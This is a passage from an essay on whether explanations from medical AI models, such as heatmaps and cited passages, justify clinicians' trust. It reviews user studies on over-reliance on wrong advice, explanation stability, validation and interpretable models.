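Clinicians' confidence can rise without a clear improvement in their accuracy. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with a model's suggested dose, and finally with an explanation as well. Their average confidence rose from 7.2 out of 10 to 7.8 and then to 8.5. Their average distance from the dose chosen by an expert panel fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89, but the improvement after the explanation was added was not statistically significant.

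### When the model is wrong

Wrong advice can persuade clinicians by itself. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. To justify trust, an explanation should help clinicians resist wrong advice.

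*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomised experiment with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

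| What the clinicians saw | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss caused by the biased model, which could be chance (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a 7.2-point recovery would leave clinicians worse off than with no AI.

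The fault in the model was visible in its explanations. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood them could have seen that the model was relying on the wrong information. More stable explanations would probably not have helped, because the clinicians did not act on the fault that these explanations already showed.

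*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point drop to argue that medicine should rely on verifying AI systems instead of explaining them. But accuracy fell further without explanations, so the experiment shows that explanations gave little protection, not that they did harm. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, provides better evidence of harm. Participants' accuracy generally fell when they saw a heatmap and recovered when they saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence.

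Other experiments also found that explanations did little to protect clinicians from a model's mistakes. In one study that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, ten clinicians followed the model 86% of the time, although the researchers had deliberately included cases it got wrong. In an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions. People had designed those heatmaps by hand, so the result concerns how radiologists respond to heatmaps rather than the quality of any explanation method.

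Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied a system that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. Like an explanation, a citation gives the reader a reason to believe the output, though it does not describe how the model computed it. The 46 physicians answered each question alone, then saw the system's answer, judged whether the passages supported it and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

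The benefit depended on whether the physicians thought a citation supported the system's answer. When they had been wrong and the system was right, they switched to its answer in 77% of cases if they thought a citation supported it, and in 34% if they did not. When they had been right and the system was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations experimentally, so harder questions may explain part of the difference.

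*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that its participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations even though they said they trusted them less. It contrasts them with 223 dermatologists in another experiment, who were more cautious. The dermatologists relied little on AI advice overall and followed correct advice more often than wrong advice.

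None of these experiments changed how stable the explanations were. The insulin study came closest. In ten cases, He and colleagues also tested explanations whose features and scores they had shuffled so that they no longer made medical sense, without telling the clinicians. With these faulty explanations, the benefit shrank and in some cases turned into harm, especially for junior doctors. Instability can be harder to notice, since each version of an explanation may look sensible on its own. A direct test would show randomly chosen groups of clinicians the same predictions with heatmaps from different training runs, and measure how often their decisions differed.

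### How instability weakens a reason

An explanation is a reason to trust a particular prediction only if explanations of wrong predictions tend to look different from explanations of correct ones. Instability makes that difference harder to see but does not always remove it, so the second premise needs a qualification.

Suppose a model is right for 90 of 100 patients, and a doctor judges whether each heatmap looks plausible. The table compares three invented cases. In the first, heatmaps look plausible for 80% of right predictions and 40% of wrong ones. In the third, heatmaps vary for reasons unrelated to the patient, so 80% look plausible whether the prediction is right or wrong. The second case is an even mixture of the other two.

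| Heatmaps that vary for irrelevant reasons | Plausible, prediction right | Plausible, prediction wrong | Chance the model is right if the heatmap is plausible | Chance it is right if the heatmap is implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 72/76 = 95% | 18/24 = 75% |
| Half | 72 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 72/78 = 92% | 18/22 = 82% |
| All | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 72/80 = 90% | 18/20 = 90% |

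In the last row, the doctor learns nothing from the heatmap, because the model was right 90% of the time anyway. In the middle row, the heatmap still helps a little. This happened in the lung cancer study described earlier, where explanations disagreed but tended to look different when a prediction was wrong.

Even in the first row, a plausible heatmap raises confidence by only five percentage points, while an implausible one lowers it by 15. When a model is usually right, clinicians therefore learn less from using heatmaps to confirm its predictions than from using them to spot possible errors.

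The kind of instability matters too. A hospital that uses one fixed network can learn how its heatmaps behave for right and wrong predictions, even if a retrained network would produce different ones. Heatmaps that change when someone adds faint noise to a scan are a more immediate problem, because two scans of the same patient on the same day could produce different explanations for the same diagnosis. If a doctor uses the bright area to locate disease, for example to choose a biopsy site, any dependence on the random seed is a serious fault.

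Stability is not enough either. The imaginary software that shows the same picture for every patient would produce stable heatmaps, and they would belong in the last row of the table.

### Untested does not mean unstable

The surveys support the third premise, even though their exact rates are uncertain. But they covered published studies, not the tools hospitals use. Many of the models in those studies are research prototypes, and manufacturers may have tested their tools' explanations without publishing the results.

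The conclusion that trust is "not yet earned" should be read literally, because a missing test is not evidence that an explanation is unstable. But the results so far are too mixed to assume that an untested explanation would pass. Most methods in the largest ECG experiment gave only moderate agreement between training runs. Clinicians should therefore give an untested explanation little weight until someone has checked it.

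Studies with users do not fill this gap, since most of them measure understanding, trust and performance, as Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues note.

### The harm depends on the use

| Use of the explanation | What can go wrong if it is unstable | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Judging one patient's result | A doctor accepts a wrong prediction or rejects a right one | Small changes to the input, on the network in use |
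| Finding faults in a model | Developers miss a fault or investigate one that does not exist | Changing the suspicious feature and measuring the effect |
| Proposing a new biomarker | Other researchers pursue a finding that depends on one training run | Retraining, then testing on new patients |
| Satisfying a regulator | The paperwork suggests that users can oversee the model when they cannot | Tests with the intended users, as well as robustness checks |

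Finding a model's faults is the use of explanations that requires the least robustness. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of hospital records. When researchers examined it, they found that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. A clue like this is valuable even if it appears in only one of five training runs, because the developers can remove the feature, retrain the model and measure the difference. But if a single explanation shows nothing suspicious, the next training run may still produce a model that relies on priest visits.

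Efforts to make explanations more plausible can also hide faults. In the insulin study, three specialists reviewed the explanations, and the researchers added constraints until the explanations matched medical knowledge. The model's top ten features then included 81% of those the specialists considered most important, up from 59%. But the constraints changed only the explanation method, not the network. One constraint reduced the emphasis on missing records, so if the network did rely on missing records, the revised explanation would be less likely to reveal it.

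A biomarker claim needs much stronger evidence. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023) trained a network to tell men's ECGs from women's, which doctors cannot do by eye. They hoped the heatmaps would reveal differences that could improve the diagnosis of heart attacks in women. In earlier research, the same explanation method, Grad-CAM, had highlighted one part of the heartbeat, the downslope of the R-wave.

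That finding did not recur when two physicians examined a sample of the new heatmaps. They could not identify any feature that the heatmaps consistently highlighted, and most heatmaps did not even mark the same part of each heartbeat within a single recording. Storås and colleagues suggest that ten-second recordings may have spread the highlighting out, and that a single representative heartbeat might work better. The network and the data also differed from those in the earlier research, so the cause is unclear. Whatever the cause, the first set of heatmaps was too little evidence for a cardiologist to accept the R-wave finding.

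Hospital staff also want to use explanations to guide treatment, which even perfect stability could not justify. In eight of the 16 studies that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed, staff wanted information they could act on, and some searched the important features for ones that treatment could change. But a feature can help predict an outcome without causing it. A model might rank a drug as a strong predictor of a poor outcome because doctors prescribe it to the sickest patients, and stopping the drug could make those patients worse.

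For a regulator, the harm is indirect. The EU's general duty of transparency sets no standard for how stable a heatmap must be. Ud Din and colleagues argue that no empirical evidence supports the assumption that any explanation at all improves safety. A rule that only required an explanation to be present could therefore make a model look safer without improving its safety.

### Relying on validation instead

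Some researchers reject the first premise. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current methods cannot justify a decision about an individual patient, and they recommend thoroughly validating the model's performance instead. One of their reasons applies even to a perfectly stable heatmap. A bright area over the lung shows where the network found something useful but not what it found, and doctors tend to assume it was whatever makes medical sense.

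Doctors prescribe many drugs, such as paracetamol, because of long experience and clinical trials, although scientists only partly understand how they work. *From Algorithm to Bedside* takes a similar approach to AI. It lists seven questions for clinicians to ask before they trust a tool, none of which concerns explanations. The questions include whether the developers studied similar patients, how the tool compares with standard care and who is accountable when it fails.

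Validation can miss a fault that is present in all the available data. A model that relies on visits from a priest would pass a test on other patients from the same hospital but could fail if the chaplaincy changed its routine. Testing at several hospitals reduces this risk, but explanations can still show developers what to test for. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help with troubleshooting and auditing models. They disagree with supporters mainly about using explanations at the bedside, where the experiments with clinicians largely support Ghassemi and colleagues.

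A doctor who knows only that a model is 90% accurate on average also can't tell which roughly ten of 100 predictions are wrong. Current explanations have not proved a good way to find those errors either. The model's confidence scores might work better, if researchers have checked them against actual error rates.

### Building the explanation in

Rudin (2019) proposes a different remedy in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, which is to use models that are interpretable by design. The central argument is that a post hoc explanation cannot match the original model completely, because if it did, it could replace the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user cannot tell which. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are generally less accurate, particularly for data with meaningful features, such as patient records.

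Borra and colleagues disagree about scans, arguing that simple transparent models often cannot handle such complex data. Networks that first predict clinical findings, or that compare an image with typical examples, are a compromise. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study at six hospitals in which 46 clinicians tried one such network for pregnancy ultrasound. Its explanations used anatomical landmarks and image quality, and the clinicians judged them useful in about three quarters of cases.

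Rudin's proposal addresses fidelity more than robustness. When the explanation is the model itself, it necessarily describes the model correctly. But a decision tree trained on a slightly different group of patients can have different rules, and earlier sections gave examples of networks whose built-in explanations varied between training runs.

A built-in explanation does not prevent misplaced trust either. In a study of six clinicians, scores for clinical features and comparisons with typical examples raised confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones. Interpretable models are a good choice where they perform as well as the alternatives, but they need the same retraining checks and user experiments.

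### Imperfect explanations can still catch errors

The best defence of untested explanations is that they can be useful even if they only sometimes alert doctors to an error. Doctors use many imperfect signs, and an explanation that exposes one serious error in 20 could be worth having. In one of the studies that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed, physicians who could not understand the reason for a recommendation relied on their own assessment instead, which is a sensible response to a bad explanation.

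Clinicians would still rely on the model if its explanations were taken away. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes the concern that people treat a black box as an authority and follow it even against contrary evidence. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the biased model did at least as much damage without explanations as with them.

However, this defence supports using explanations as a reason for doubt, not as a reason for trust. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians resisted wrong answers well when the citations looked unconvincing, but poorly when the citations looked good. The same physicians also kept their own wrong answer in 33 of 50 cases in which the system was right but its citations looked unconvincing. An unstable heatmap would produce more such false alarms, and staff who see many of them may stop paying attention.

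The design of an explanation may matter more than whether there is one. Ud Din and colleagues found the most consistent benefits for explanations that show similar cases or an altered version of the image. One design, which made readers compare the evidence for and against a diagnosis, improved accuracy and brought trust closer in line with the model's performance. But only ten clinicians took part in that study, and the largest study in this group, with 118 participants, did not use medical experts.

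Such a design could show how stable the explanations are. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that inconsistencies in a language model's explanations affect how much people rely on its answers. Clinicians can take inconsistencies into account only if they know about them. A display could help by showing only the regions highlighted in most of five training runs, or by marking the others as uncertain. An experiment would need to test whether this improves clinicians' decisions.

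### Accuracy is a separate matter

The low rates of robustness testing are not evidence that medical models are inaccurate. Measures of accuracy do not depend on the heatmap, so a study that never tested its explanations may still have tested its predictions on thousands of patients at several hospitals. The ECG networks described earlier were highly accurate even though most of their maps changed considerably between training runs.

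A convincing heatmap can lead clinicians to trust a poorly validated model, and a confusing one can lead them to distrust a good model. The two physicians in the study by Storås and colleagues had less confidence in the network after seeing its heatmaps, although its accuracy on the test ECGs, 74%, had not changed. Storås and colleagues thought the explanation method was most likely to blame, not the network.

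A failed retraining check can still be a sign of a problem with the predictions, as the hippocampus example showed, but confirming the problem requires testing the predictions at another hospital.

Suppose a hospital has good evidence that a model is right for 90% of patients like its own, but the model's heatmaps are untested. A doctor should start with 90% confidence in the model's answer for the next patient, and the heatmap should not change that figure much. The hospital would still have all its evidence that the model works if it switched the heatmaps off.
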